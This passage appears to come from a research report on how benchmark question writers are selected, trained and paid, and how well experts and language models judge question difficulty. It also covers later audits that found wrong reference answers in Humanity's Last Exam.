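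Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, also judged questions by their value as training data. They randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a live model to fool. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other such questions, but worse on a varied collection of ordinary test sets. Writers who practise against a model may learn only that model's weaknesses.

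### Qualification tests

The clearest figures on selection come from people who rate texts rather than write questions. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers a short lesson on judging summaries and then a test. Workers passed if they made at most one mistake, judged against the researchers' own ratings, and only 26 did. Those 26 then got ten longer tasks, about an hour of work, and 12 finished them all. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

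On a new rating task, eight of the 12 had an alpha of 0.53 among themselves, compared with 0.08 among workers who had not taken the tests. The difference comes mostly from selection, since the lesson was brief and nobody received further teaching.

Yet the selected workers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with those of experts on a sample of 50 questions. The confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantial, but the study provides no evidence that it is. The workers agreed with each other, but they may have agreed on the wrong standard. A screen for question writers could likewise produce a team whose members agree on what "hard" means but are all wrong, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

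Recent projects use qualification tests for different purposes. *SafeTutors* used one to select people and replaced an undergraduate who failed. *MENLO* (2025), a dataset that rates how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages, used a practice test mainly to decide who needed more training, and expert annotators who scored below 80% trained again.

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a paper on finding arguments with unstated parts in tweets, candidates first completed a screening task. Those who passed labelled a practice batch, and an expert went through their systematic errors with them, which the paper calls a "calibration step". None of these three projects had a comparison group, so they show current practice but not whether it works.

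### Feedback and pay since 2025

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year as they wrote conversations meant to be difficult for AI assistants that answer from a set of documents. Seven annotators at IBM could message or call the researchers directly. Another 40, at an outside company, received instructions and feedback through an intermediary. Reviewers accepted 87% of the conversations from the IBM group and 69% of those from the outside group. The outside company had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations before this review, so about 42% of the outside group's conversations would have passed both reviews.

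Direct feedback should not be credited with all of this. The IBM annotators earned an hourly wage, while the others were paid for each accepted conversation. Most of the IBM group had at least five years' experience, while most of the outside annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The IBM annotators also did the reviewing, and they may have preferred work that resembled their own.

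The change within each group is more informative about training. In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers then showed them harder examples and told them to ask questions that the AI would answer badly enough to need correcting. Corrections per question rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 in the outside group and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the IBM group, so the gains were similar with or without direct contact. But the researchers had also added hints and a checklist to the writing software, and the outside group's figure leaves out the 309 rejected conversations. Writers may also have made more corrections simply because they knew the researchers wanted them.

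Practice alone can change how people work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence became faster and more confident over time, and wrote more detailed descriptions. But greater confidence is useful in a question writer only if their judgements also improve.

In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) gave writers feedback as they typed. Each trivia question has a series of clues that become easier, and after every sentence the writer saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence. Writers revised any early clue that let the model guess the answer. Six experienced writers and ten editors produced 243 questions this way, so the project combined selection with feedback. The feedback covered only what was hard for the model, so the writers had to judge for themselves what was hard for people.

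Pay can also change what writers aim for. For *ELAIPBENCH*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) paid writers 30 yuan (about $4) for each question about an AI research paper, plus a difficulty bonus that depended on how another expert did with the full paper. The bonus was zero if the expert answered correctly within 20 minutes, 30 yuan if the expert took longer, and 60 yuan if the expert got it wrong.

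Even with this incentive, 67% of the questions initially failed a check because at least one of three small models answered them correctly, although all the writers had published research in the field. Since nobody worked for a flat rate, it is impossible to tell whether the bonus helped.

The bonus also rewarded unsound questions, and the safeguard against them was weak. Before the timed attempt, a verifier had to reach the writer's answer from selected excerpts of the paper, and the verifier and writer both received a bonus if they agreed. The verifier therefore had a reason to guess what the writer had in mind. In the finished benchmark, the expert had failed on 209 of the 403 questions, and no model scored above 1% on those. If each question has four options, random guessing among the allowed combinations would score at least 10%. Either carefully designed wrong options or wrong reference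 answers could push models' scores below chance.

### Solving compared with reading solutions

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested the kind of practice that *LiveBrowseComp* relies on, but with solvers rather than writers. They assigned nearly 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers in rotation to five groups and gave them web-search puzzles that usually needed several searches. One group had no training, one solved two puzzles, one solved two and then saw expert solutions, one read two expert solutions, and one checked two solutions by other workers. Everyone then attempted the same five new puzzles.

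| Training | Workers who started | Finished at least one test puzzle | Test accuracy | Training pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 397 | 53% | 48% | None |
| Solving | 372 | 25% | 54% | $2.43 |
| Solving, then seeing solutions | 372 | 26% | 51% | $2.44 |
| Reading expert solutions | 362 | 52% | 61% | $0.20 |
| Checking other workers' solutions | 369 | 44% | 55% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions gave the best results and cost a twelfth as much as solving. Among workers who completed all five test puzzles, readers averaged 61%, solvers 55% and untrained workers 50%. The 11-point gap between readers and untrained workers has a margin of error of about 6 points, so reading almost certainly helped. The gaps between solvers and each of the other two groups are smaller than their margins of error, which are about 8 points.

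Training can unintentionally select workers, because some drop out. About three quarters of the workers in the two solving groups left without finishing a test puzzle, compared with about half of the readers. If those who left were mostly weaker searchers, the solving groups' scores are too high and reading has a larger advantage than the results suggest. The bias could run the other way if most of them had better-paid work to do.

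Seeing the solution after an attempt did not visibly help either, which is surprising because it should show solvers what went wrong. Tiredness may be part of the reason, since both solving groups spent less than seven minutes on each test puzzle, while readers spent nearly ten. Readers may also have learned from the expert solutions how thoroughly to search, before forming a quicker habit.

In a second experiment, checking other workers' solutions helped even more than reading expert solutions, provided the researchers first filtered the workers' solutions by length. The workers had recorded their failed attempts, so anyone checking a solution could see where the search went wrong. That would be useful for question writers, who need to know which clues mislead people.

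These results do not settle whether solving questions helps people write them. Solving two puzzles of a few minutes each is very different from working on ten BrowseComp questions with a two-hour minimum. Someone who reads a good solution may also learn how to search without learning how hard the search was.

### The missing experiment

No known study has randomly assigned people to solve reference questions before writing their own. Such an experiment would need three groups. One would receive only the writing guidelines. Another would also read ten BrowseComp questions with their solutions, including the searcher's wrong turns. The third would attempt the same ten questions under *LiveBrowseComp*'s two-hour rule and then see the solutions.

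Everyone in the solving group would go on to write, including those who solved nothing. If some were dropped, a better result could come from losing the weak writers, which was the problem with the feedback groups in Nangia and colleagues. To measure selection separately, the guidelines-only group would take the ten-question screen after finishing its drafts. The screen could not have influenced those drafts, so if people with higher scores wrote better questions, the screen would be useful for selection.

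Having to solve for 16 hours or more would make many recruits drop out. The researchers could give every recruit a short search test before assigning the groups, to see whether those who leave differ from those who stay. They could also hold back a large part of the pay until the drafts are finished.

All the writers would work from the same kinds of seed facts, submit ten drafts each, and estimate for each draft what share of solvers would find the answer within two hours. Comparing these estimates with the actual solve rates would directly measure how well calibrated the writers are, which no benchmark team appears to have done. It would also identify writers who reach the right difficulty by luck or because their seed facts are obscure.

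New solvers would then spend up to two hours on each draft, without knowing which group wrote it. Each solver would receive questions from all three groups, mixed with BrowseComp questions that none of the writers had seen. The aim is to match the BrowseComp solve rate, so questions that nobody can solve would be as bad a result as questions that are too easy.

Separate verifiers, given the evidence, would check every draft for soundness and look for rival answers. The researchers would report the share of sound drafts in each group and the solve rate on the sound drafts alone. Without the soundness check, a group that had learned to write vague clues would appear to have learned to write hard questions. Solvers would also see the easy drafts, because those drafts show how well the training worked.

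With 20 writers per group, ten drafts per writer and one attempt at each draft, the solvers would make 600 attempts. If they solve 30%, this would take about 1,000 hours and cost about $9,700 at the *LiveBrowseComp* wage. Having the solving group attempt its ten questions would cost at least another $3,000, and screening the guidelines-only group later would cost about the same. These estimates exclude the cost of writing and verification.

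This experiment would detect only large effects. Writers differ, so ten drafts by one person are less informative than ten drafts by ten people. If the true solve rate of a writer's questions varies between writers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 13 points. Doubling the number of drafts per writer reduces it to 11, while doubling the number of writers reduces it to 9.

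A smaller version could drop the guidelines-only group and compare only reading with solving. If writers who spent two hours reading solutions judged difficulty as well as those who spent at least 16 hours searching for them, a team could save at least $130 per writer and spend it on checking the questions.

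## What testing research says about judging difficulty

Examination boards have spent decades comparing experts' estimates of difficulty with actual solve rates. They need the estimates to set pass marks. A hard paper should have a lower pass mark than an easy one, and a board may have to set the mark before any candidate has sat the paper.

### The Angoff method

The most common procedure takes its name from the American testing specialist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Boards vary the details, but it usually works like this:

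1. The board recruits a panel of judges who know the subject. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, suggest 10 to 15 people.
2. The judges agree on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone with just enough skill to pass.
3. The judges often take the test themselves. Questionmark (2013), an assessment software company, lists this as one of five key steps.
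4. For each question, each judge estimates the percentage of borderline candidates who would answer correctly.
5. The judges discuss their estimates, and the board may show them real solve rates. They can then revise.
6. The board adds up each judge's percentages and averages the totals. The result is the recommended pass mark.

Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
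|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Total marks | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The pass mark is 2.3 out of 4. Suppose the board then tells the judges that only 40% of all candidates answered question 2 correctly. Borderline candidates probably did a little worse, so the judges lower their average estimate for that question from 65% to 35%, and the pass mark falls to 2.0.

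Judges A and B disagree about every question but reach the same total. A sensible pass mark therefore doesn't prove that the judges can estimate how hard individual questions are, as a benchmark writer must.

### How close experts come

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their 724 students would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers predicted the performance of their students as a whole more accurately than that of borderline students, but neither prediction was very accurate. Benchmark writers have to imagine the solver, without the knowledge these teachers had of the people taking the test.

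In *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, Bramley (2020) gives 0.6 as a representative correlation between judges' estimates and actual results in published Angoff studies. It is hard to tell from a correlation alone whether such estimates are useful.

Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, compared judged difficulty with real difficulty for questions from six mathematics exam papers for 16-year-olds in England. Judges had picked the harder question in each of many pairs, and a statistical model turned their choices into a difficulty scale. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper, so Benton could measure real difficulty by the average share of the marks that candidates earned on each question. The correlations between judged and real difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57.

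Benton then drew single students at random and used each one's marks as a measure of difficulty. On most of the papers, one student's answers were about as informative as the whole panel of experts, and five students' answers were almost always more informative than the panel.

The experts' judgements also did little to improve predictions of a question's result. Predictions based on them were typically off by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 for guessing the paper's average for every question.

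High correlations in other studies can be misleading, because they depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If an exam board added a few sums like 3 + 4 to an advanced paper, the judges would rank those correctly and their correlation would rise, even though they were no better at judging the other questions. Benton lists a study of American college-admission mathematics with a correlation of about 0.8 and a typical error of 19 points, and one of a British road haulage test with a correlation of 0.18 and a typical error of 17 points. The predictions with the much lower correlation were slightly more accurate. Writers who all aim for BrowseComp's difficulty would produce questions in a fairly narrow range, so their estimates could correlate weakly with the true difficulty even if they were reasonably close.

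Judges' errors on individual questions only partly cancel out over a whole exam paper. Benton split one paper into random halves 100 times, and in 28 of the splits, the half that the judges considered harder was actually easier.

Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to estimate the difficulty of 112 true/false questions from two university courses on machine learning. The professors knew the field but had never taught these courses. They received the correct answers and one example with its real solve rate. The rank correlations between their estimates and the students' results ranged from −0.01 to 0.24.

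The most accurate professor on each exam was typically off by about 18 percentage points. A model that always predicted the average solve rate was off by 17 points on one exam and 13 on the other. The professors couldn't have done this because they had seen only one real solve rate and didn't know the average. True/false questions are also an awkward test of how well people judge difficulty, because students who know nothing still get about half of them right by guessing.

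### Ranking and absolute difficulty

A judge can put questions in the right order and still be wrong about how hard they are. Suppose 60% of candidates solve one question, 40% solve a second and 20% solve a third, and a judge estimates 90%, 70% and 50%. The ranking is perfect, but every estimate is 30 points too high. Another judge who estimates 40% for all three hasn't ranked them at all, but is never off by more than 20 points.

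Earlier research suggested that experts are better at ranking questions by difficulty than at making absolute estimates, so some boards only ask them to compare questions. Benton's results show that experts' rankings can be poor too. According to Bramley, judges making absolute estimates also tend to think that hard questions are easier than they are and that easy questions are harder. If benchmark writers make the same mistake, they may think 30% of people can solve a question that only 10% can.

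Writers told to match BrowseComp's difficulty have to make an absolute judgement, but they only have to make a comparison if asked whether a draft is harder than one particular BrowseComp question. Hoffman et al. (2010) combined the two approaches by giving judges a rating scale marked with test questions whose solve rates were known. The judges' average ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.65 to 0.73, slightly above Bramley's representative figure, though different tests and judges could account for the gap. A benchmark team could build a similar scale from its reference questions, but it would first need enough human attempts at each one to know the solve rates.

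### Taking the test and seeing the answers

Judges who take the test experience the questions as candidates do, but their own results influence their estimates of difficulty. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them. The judges expected fewer borderline candidates to solve the questions that the judges had got wrong.

Some of this is reasonable, since a question that an expert gets wrong is probably hard. But in *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff-Style Standard Setting Judgments*, Margolis, Mee and colleagues (2016) found that whether a judge had answered a question correctly still affected the judge's estimate after they accounted for how hard the question seemed and how strict the judge was. In a second study, giving judges the correct answers had no such effect. Apparently a question looks easier to someone who could answer it than to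 someone who has only been told the answer.

The ten-question exercise in *LiveBrowseComp* could have the same effect. A recruit who knows the subject of a question may remember it as easy, while another recruit remembers it as the hardest of the ten.

Writers know the answers to their own questions, which may distort their judgement of difficulty. Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022), in *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions (VSAQs)*, found that knowing the answers can improve that judgement. They had 23 medical teachers apply the Angoff method to 50 questions in two formats, five-option multiple choice and short written answer. About half the teachers received the correct answers with explanations.

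| Format | Pass mark, judges with answers | Pass mark, judges without answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five options | 61% | 61% |
| Short written answer | 50% | 64% |

Students had previously scored 21 points lower on the written format, so the judges with answers were more realistic about it than the judges without, who didn't seem to notice that it was harder. Sam and colleagues suggest that judges could tell from the list of accepted answers how difficult a question was. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had only 11 or 12 people and the 14-point difference narrowly missed the researchers' strict significance threshold.

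These judges read the answer and explanation supplied with each question. A benchmark writer chooses every clue to fit the answer, which could make the solution seem more obvious to the writer than to a judge, though neither study tested this.

### Seeing real results

Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) note in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* that experts have considerable difficulty making Angoff judgements without data on candidates' performance. Some critics regard the need for such data as a fatal flaw in the method.

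Novaković (2008), in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, separated the effect of performance data from the effect of discussion. Seven judges estimated the difficulty of two multiple-choice tests for fitness instructors at home, then met to revise their estimates. For the first test, they revised after discussion alone. For the second, they also saw the share of students who had answered each question correctly.

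| | First test: discussion only | Second test: discussion and data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with borderline students' results, before | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Correlation afterwards | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Recommended pass mark, before | 21 of 27 | 20 of 28 |
| Recommended pass mark afterwards | 21 of 27 | 19 of 28 |

Discussion alone didn't help. Similarly, *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, concludes that a second round of estimates is redundant unless the judges receive new data. When given data, Novaković's judges ranked the questions more accurately but remained too optimistic. Earlier results on the same questions implied a pass mark of 18 for both tests.

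The improvement on the second test is less impressive because the judges saw results for the same questions they were rating, and could have moved their estimates towards those numbers. But Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, found that experts who had answered a question correctly tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty, even when the data contradicted it.

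For benchmark writers, it matters more whether feedback on old questions improves judgements of new ones. Bejar, in *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, tested this using questions that asked students to spot or correct errors in written English. Four professional test developers took part, with between 3 and 20 years' experience of such tests. For each practice question, they wrote down an estimate of its difficulty, discussed it and estimated again. They then saw the real difficulty and which wrong options students had chosen, and tried to explain why their own estimates had been wrong.

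After three three-hour sessions, the developers' combined estimates still correlated below 0.5 with real difficulty. Bejar arranged four more sessions, each concentrating on particular kinds of error, such as faulty comparisons. The developers then rated 100 questions without feedback. Their estimates still fell well short of the 0.8 correlation Bejar thought necessary before estimates could replace trying the questions out on students.

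By then the developers agreed closely, with reliabilities above 0.9. Much of that agreement probably came from discussing each question first and using the same table of average difficulties. They couldn't explain why two questions that tested the same error differed in difficulty, and they described the exercise as useful but frustrating.

### The expert blind spot and contest testing

The education researchers Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger studied what they and their colleagues called the "expert blind spot", in which knowing a subject well makes it harder to see what beginners find difficult. They asked mathematics teachers to rank algebra problems by how hard students would find them. High-school teachers tended to expect word problems to be harder than the matching equations, but students often did better on the word problems, which they could work out informally without knowing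 algebraic notation.

In *How I Write Math Contest Problems*, trangium describes a similar problem in writing for a university mathematics tournament. Easy problems all look equally straightforward to an experienced writer, who can also underestimate hard ones because they already know the trick. For a contest of 10 to 15 problems, trangium shifts the difficulty about two places easier to get the intended level. This is one organiser's rule of thumb, based on how earlier contests turned out.

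Many contests don't rely on the author's judgement of difficulty. *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes* (vEnhance, 2020) describes how an American mathematics olympiad chooses its six problems. Authors submit a rough estimate of difficulty, which the organiser uses only to notice gaps, such as a lack of easy geometry. Between 10 and 25 reviewers then try the problems and rate them over several weeks. They see the solutions only about halfway through, so they have time to get stuck first.

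Reviewers get the problems in random order, because those who saw them sorted by difficulty were influenced by the numbering. Even the label "C7" suggested a hard problem to people familiar with international olympiad lists, so the organiser writes "C-07" instead. Finally, five to ten people who haven't seen any of the problems try the draft paper under roughly exam conditions.

The programming site behind CodeChef's *Become a Problem Setter* defines its difficulty levels partly by target solve rates:

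| Level | Ten-day contest | 2.5-hour contest | 3-hour contest for school students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Easy | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Easy-medium | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium-hard | At most 5% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

Each label corresponds to a target solve rate, which varies between contests because the contestants and the time available differ. This gives "medium" a much more definite meaning than "as hard as BrowseComp". The site describes the rates as indicators and its classifications as approximate.

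CodeChef also has a kind of entry screen, in which applicants whom nobody at the site can vouch for need a strong contest rating. That rating reflects far more solving than ten questions. A tester then attempts each new problem independently and checks its difficulty level. If someone finds a fault after the contest starts, both the setter and the tester lose their fee for that problem. This gives both of them a reason to look for unsound problems, which a bonus for defeating solvers does not.

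### Predictions by language models

Language models can now outperform some experts at judging difficulty, but not by much. Zotos and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 the same instructions as the professors. When it rated one question at a time, its rank correlations were 0.28 and 0.35 on the two exams, higher than any professor's. But its typical errors, 19 and 17 points, were larger than those from guessing the average.

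*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten medical teachers with five language models on a 120-question exam. Both groups recommended a pass mark of about 69%. The models' average estimates correlated at 0.55 with the results of 73 students, compared with 0.44 for the teachers. The paper names some of the models inconsistently, so it is unclear which versions produced this result.

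Other researchers have had less success with model estimates. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models estimated what percentage of American school students would solve mathematics problems, and the correlations with the real percentages were all between −0.14 and 0.14. Having models simulate students of different abilities worked better. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) reports that models' difficulty ratings for Portuguese reading questions agreed more with experts than with students' results. If a team uses a model to check its writers' estimates, the two may therefore agree even when both are wrong.

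More capable models aren't necessarily better judges of difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1 made the most accurate predictions for a reading and writing test, while the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. All the models had trouble recognising hard questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise found that larger models' estimates were not reliably closer to the difficulty students experienced, because the models had trouble setting aside their own knowledge, a problem that resembles the expert blind spot.

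Researchers can also have models answer the questions and measure how uncertain they are. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tests this on two medical licensing exams. The probability that a model gave to the correct option correlated with real difficulty at up to 0.33 on the first exam and 0.39 on the second. Whether the model was right correlated at no more than 0.27 on the second exam. A benchmark filter that records only whether a model succeeds discards some of this information.

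Zotos and colleagues trained a statistical model on the uncertainties of nine language models and reached rank correlations of 0.81 on one exam and 0.58 on another. However, they had only about 12 test questions for the first exam and 11 for the second. With 11 questions, an observed correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.88.

All of these studies used exam questions, whose difficulty depends mostly on the text and on what students have learned. The difficulty of a search question also depends on which pages exist and how a search engine ranks them. A model that reads only the question can't account for a newspaper story that contains the answer.

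### From judging questions to writing them

Angoff judges rate existing questions, while benchmark writers have to produce new ones and decide when to stop revising. Writers therefore submit the drafts they believe are hard enough, which makes errors of judgement more serious.

Suppose drafts have an average solve rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 22 points, similar to the mathematics papers in Benton's study, and a writer's estimates correlate at 0.5 with the true solve rates. The writer picks a draft that seems two standard deviations harder than average. If the writer's judgement were perfect, the draft's solve rate would be 6%. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected solve rate is 28%, and about a third of such drafts would fall outside the range from 9% to 47%. Some would be far too easy, like the 76 BrowseComp-ZH drafts that colleagues solved within ten minutes.

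Solving reference questions first may improve writers' judgement. But the recruits for *LiveBrowseComp* have little to calibrate against besides their own results, and relying on those may lead them to misjudge difficulty, as it does Angoff judges. If the recruits all attempted the same ten questions, the team could tell each recruit how many others solved each one. This would take little extra work, since the recruits have already made their attempts.

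Bejar's results are still a reason for caution. Four experienced test developers had 21 hours of training, with real results for far more than ten questions, and still did not judge difficulty accurately enough. Search questions may be easier to judge than grammar questions in one respect, because a writer can sometimes count the films or lighthouses a solver would have to check, but nobody appears to have tested whether this helps.

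Benton's comparison also suggests that one independent attempt can be as informative about difficulty as a panel's opinion, which favours spending money on solvers over lengthy discussions among writers. The writers' estimates could still serve as an early warning, as they do in the mathematics olympiad. A team could ask for an estimate with every draft and, before paying three solvers to attempt the question, send back any draft that even the writer thinks most people would solve.

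## Audits of hard questions after release

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI invited experts to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from early 2025. They paid for difficult questions and used AI models to test how difficult they were. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Under the published procedure, contributors did not have to solve anyone else's questions first.

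### How HLE chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* had a prize fund of $500,000. Scale Labs' project page lists $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first tested every question on several leading AI models. Exact-answer questions passed only if every model got them wrong, and multiple-choice questions passed only if the models did no better than chance. The paper logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

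Those questions went to human reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale AI found through Outlier, its platform for freelance experts. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question and sent comments to its writer. In the second round, the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the best questions.

Under the review instructions, a question should have "an objectively correct, univocal answer". But reviewers did not have to verify the writer's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and the instructions listed the average review time as three to five minutes. At four minutes per review and two reviews per question, the first round would have taken about 1,700 hours for all 13,000 questions. Each question would have received only eight minutes, too little to redo a long calculation or read the papers behind an answer.

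The organisers first released 2,700 questions and offered a bounty to anyone who found errors. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Removing them probably raised the share of wrong reference answers slightly, because a model can only match a reference answer by searching if something on the web agrees with it. After replacing some of the removed questions, the organisers settled on 2,500 in April 2025.

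### Two estimates of the error rate

In July 2025, four months after the bounty closed, FutureHouse published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse builds AI agents that search scientific literature, and the questions had puzzled its staff when they tested an agent on them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers.

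FutureHouse describes this as a 95% margin, but a margin that narrow would require about 580 questions, more than HLE has in chemistry and biology, which together make up less than a fifth of it. The figure matches one standard error for a sample of 150. If it is a standard error, the 95% margin is about 7 points.

One of the questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objects that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published figures for the noble gases on Earth. It also considers the question trivia rather than research-level science.

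Another question is how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable once punctured in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, so an ampoule would have to be used at once. A slide from a pharmacy board meeting could easily suggest that the hour applies to both, and FutureHouse says this is why AI research tools often repeat HLE's answer.

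Phan and colleagues then ran their own expert review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They reported 15.4% for HLE as a whole.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for counting a question as faulty. Phan and colleagues calculate that their figure would rise from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Sampling error could account for the other four points.

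Relying on one reviewer per question inflates the count of faulty questions. Suppose 18 of every 100 questions are faulty and every reviewer notices them, but each reviewer also wrongly objects to one sound question in ten. A single reviewer would then flag 26 of the 100, about eight of them by mistake. More opinions on each question would remove most of those mistaken objections. But on very specialised questions, the lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the subject, so a majority can be wrong too.

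The two teams also counted slightly different things. A paper that contradicts an answer doesn't prove it wrong, since papers contradict one another, and an ambiguous question may be unsound even if no paper contradicts its answer. Phan and colleagues measured disagreement among experts. They say their rate is typical of expert-level benchmarks and that physicians often disagree about complex cases. That may be true of medicine, but HLE's guidelines asked for a single objectively correct answer, and if experts still disagree about a question after review, it doesn't have one that a benchmark can use.

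### Correcting the whole set

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question's text, answer and explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which helped show where an answer might be wrong. In-house experts then made the decision, passing 668 questions as originally released.

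Two outside teams then independently proposed corrections to the faulty questions, without changing what each question was meant to test. In-house experts chose one version or combined the two. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 undecided.

These figures do not mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. The team repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and put questions from other fields in the undecided group if it could not check them confidently. Many of the 1,143 repaired questions had a fault only in the writer's explanation, which does not affect scores.

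The effect of corrections on scores gives an estimate of how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and reported results separately for questions whose text or answer had changed. The last column in this table is calculated from their results.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Unchanged questions (calculated) |
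|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 divided by 38.04, or 26%. The share is also 26% for four of the other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the text or answer that the team could correct, not counting any faults among the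 undecided questions.

This is more than the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues report. Some of the corrections may have been precautions, such as clarifying the notation in a question experts could already answer.

Correcting the errors didn't change the ranking of the models, except to break a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. But it did change the gaps between them. GPT-5.2 was seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions and five points behind on the corrected ones. Someone who only wanted to know which model is better could have used the faulty version without much harm, but it would have misled anyone trying to find out how much expert knowledge a model has.

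Models were also less confident when a question's text was faulty, and their average stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the team repaired the text. A benchmark team could therefore check the questions with low confidence first, although this check would miss a clearly worded question with a wrong answer key.

### A question whose answer changed

One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a technique for making language models generate text faster. A small draft model proposes the next few words, and a larger target model checks them together. The algorithm accepts a proposed word t with probability

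r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

If the draft model gives a word a 20% chance and the target model gives it 10%, the algorithm accepts the word half the time. If the target model gives it 30%, the ratio of target to draft probability is above 1, so the algorithm always accepts the word. The question is about the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check that uses the same model as both draft and target. The two probabilities are then equal, so the ratio is 1 and the algorithm accepts every word.

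HLE's reference answer for the acceptance rate was "less than 1". The question's writer reasoned that a graphics processor uses one routine to generate words one at a time and another to check several together. The two routines round numbers differently, so the probabilities don't match exactly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the acceptance rate is a property of the algorithm and the rounding errors come from the hardware.

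The original answer isn't absurd, because programmers run sanity checks on real machines, where the rate might well be 0.999. But a solver can't tell which of the two answers the writer wants. Adding "ignoring rounding errors" to the question would settle this better than only changing the answer.

It would also make the question easy, since anyone who knows the formula can give the answer. The question probably passed HLE's filter only because its reference answer was "less than 1", so models that used the formula and answered 1 were marked wrong.

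Other errors were less subtle. In a database question about the cost of combining two tables, the writer's solution first shrank the tables, which required storing intermediate results that the question had ruled out. In an algebraic geometry question, the auditors found that the official formula failed on small cases. A specialist might have found that mistake in the five minutes reviewers had by trying the smallest case.

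### The makers' later versions

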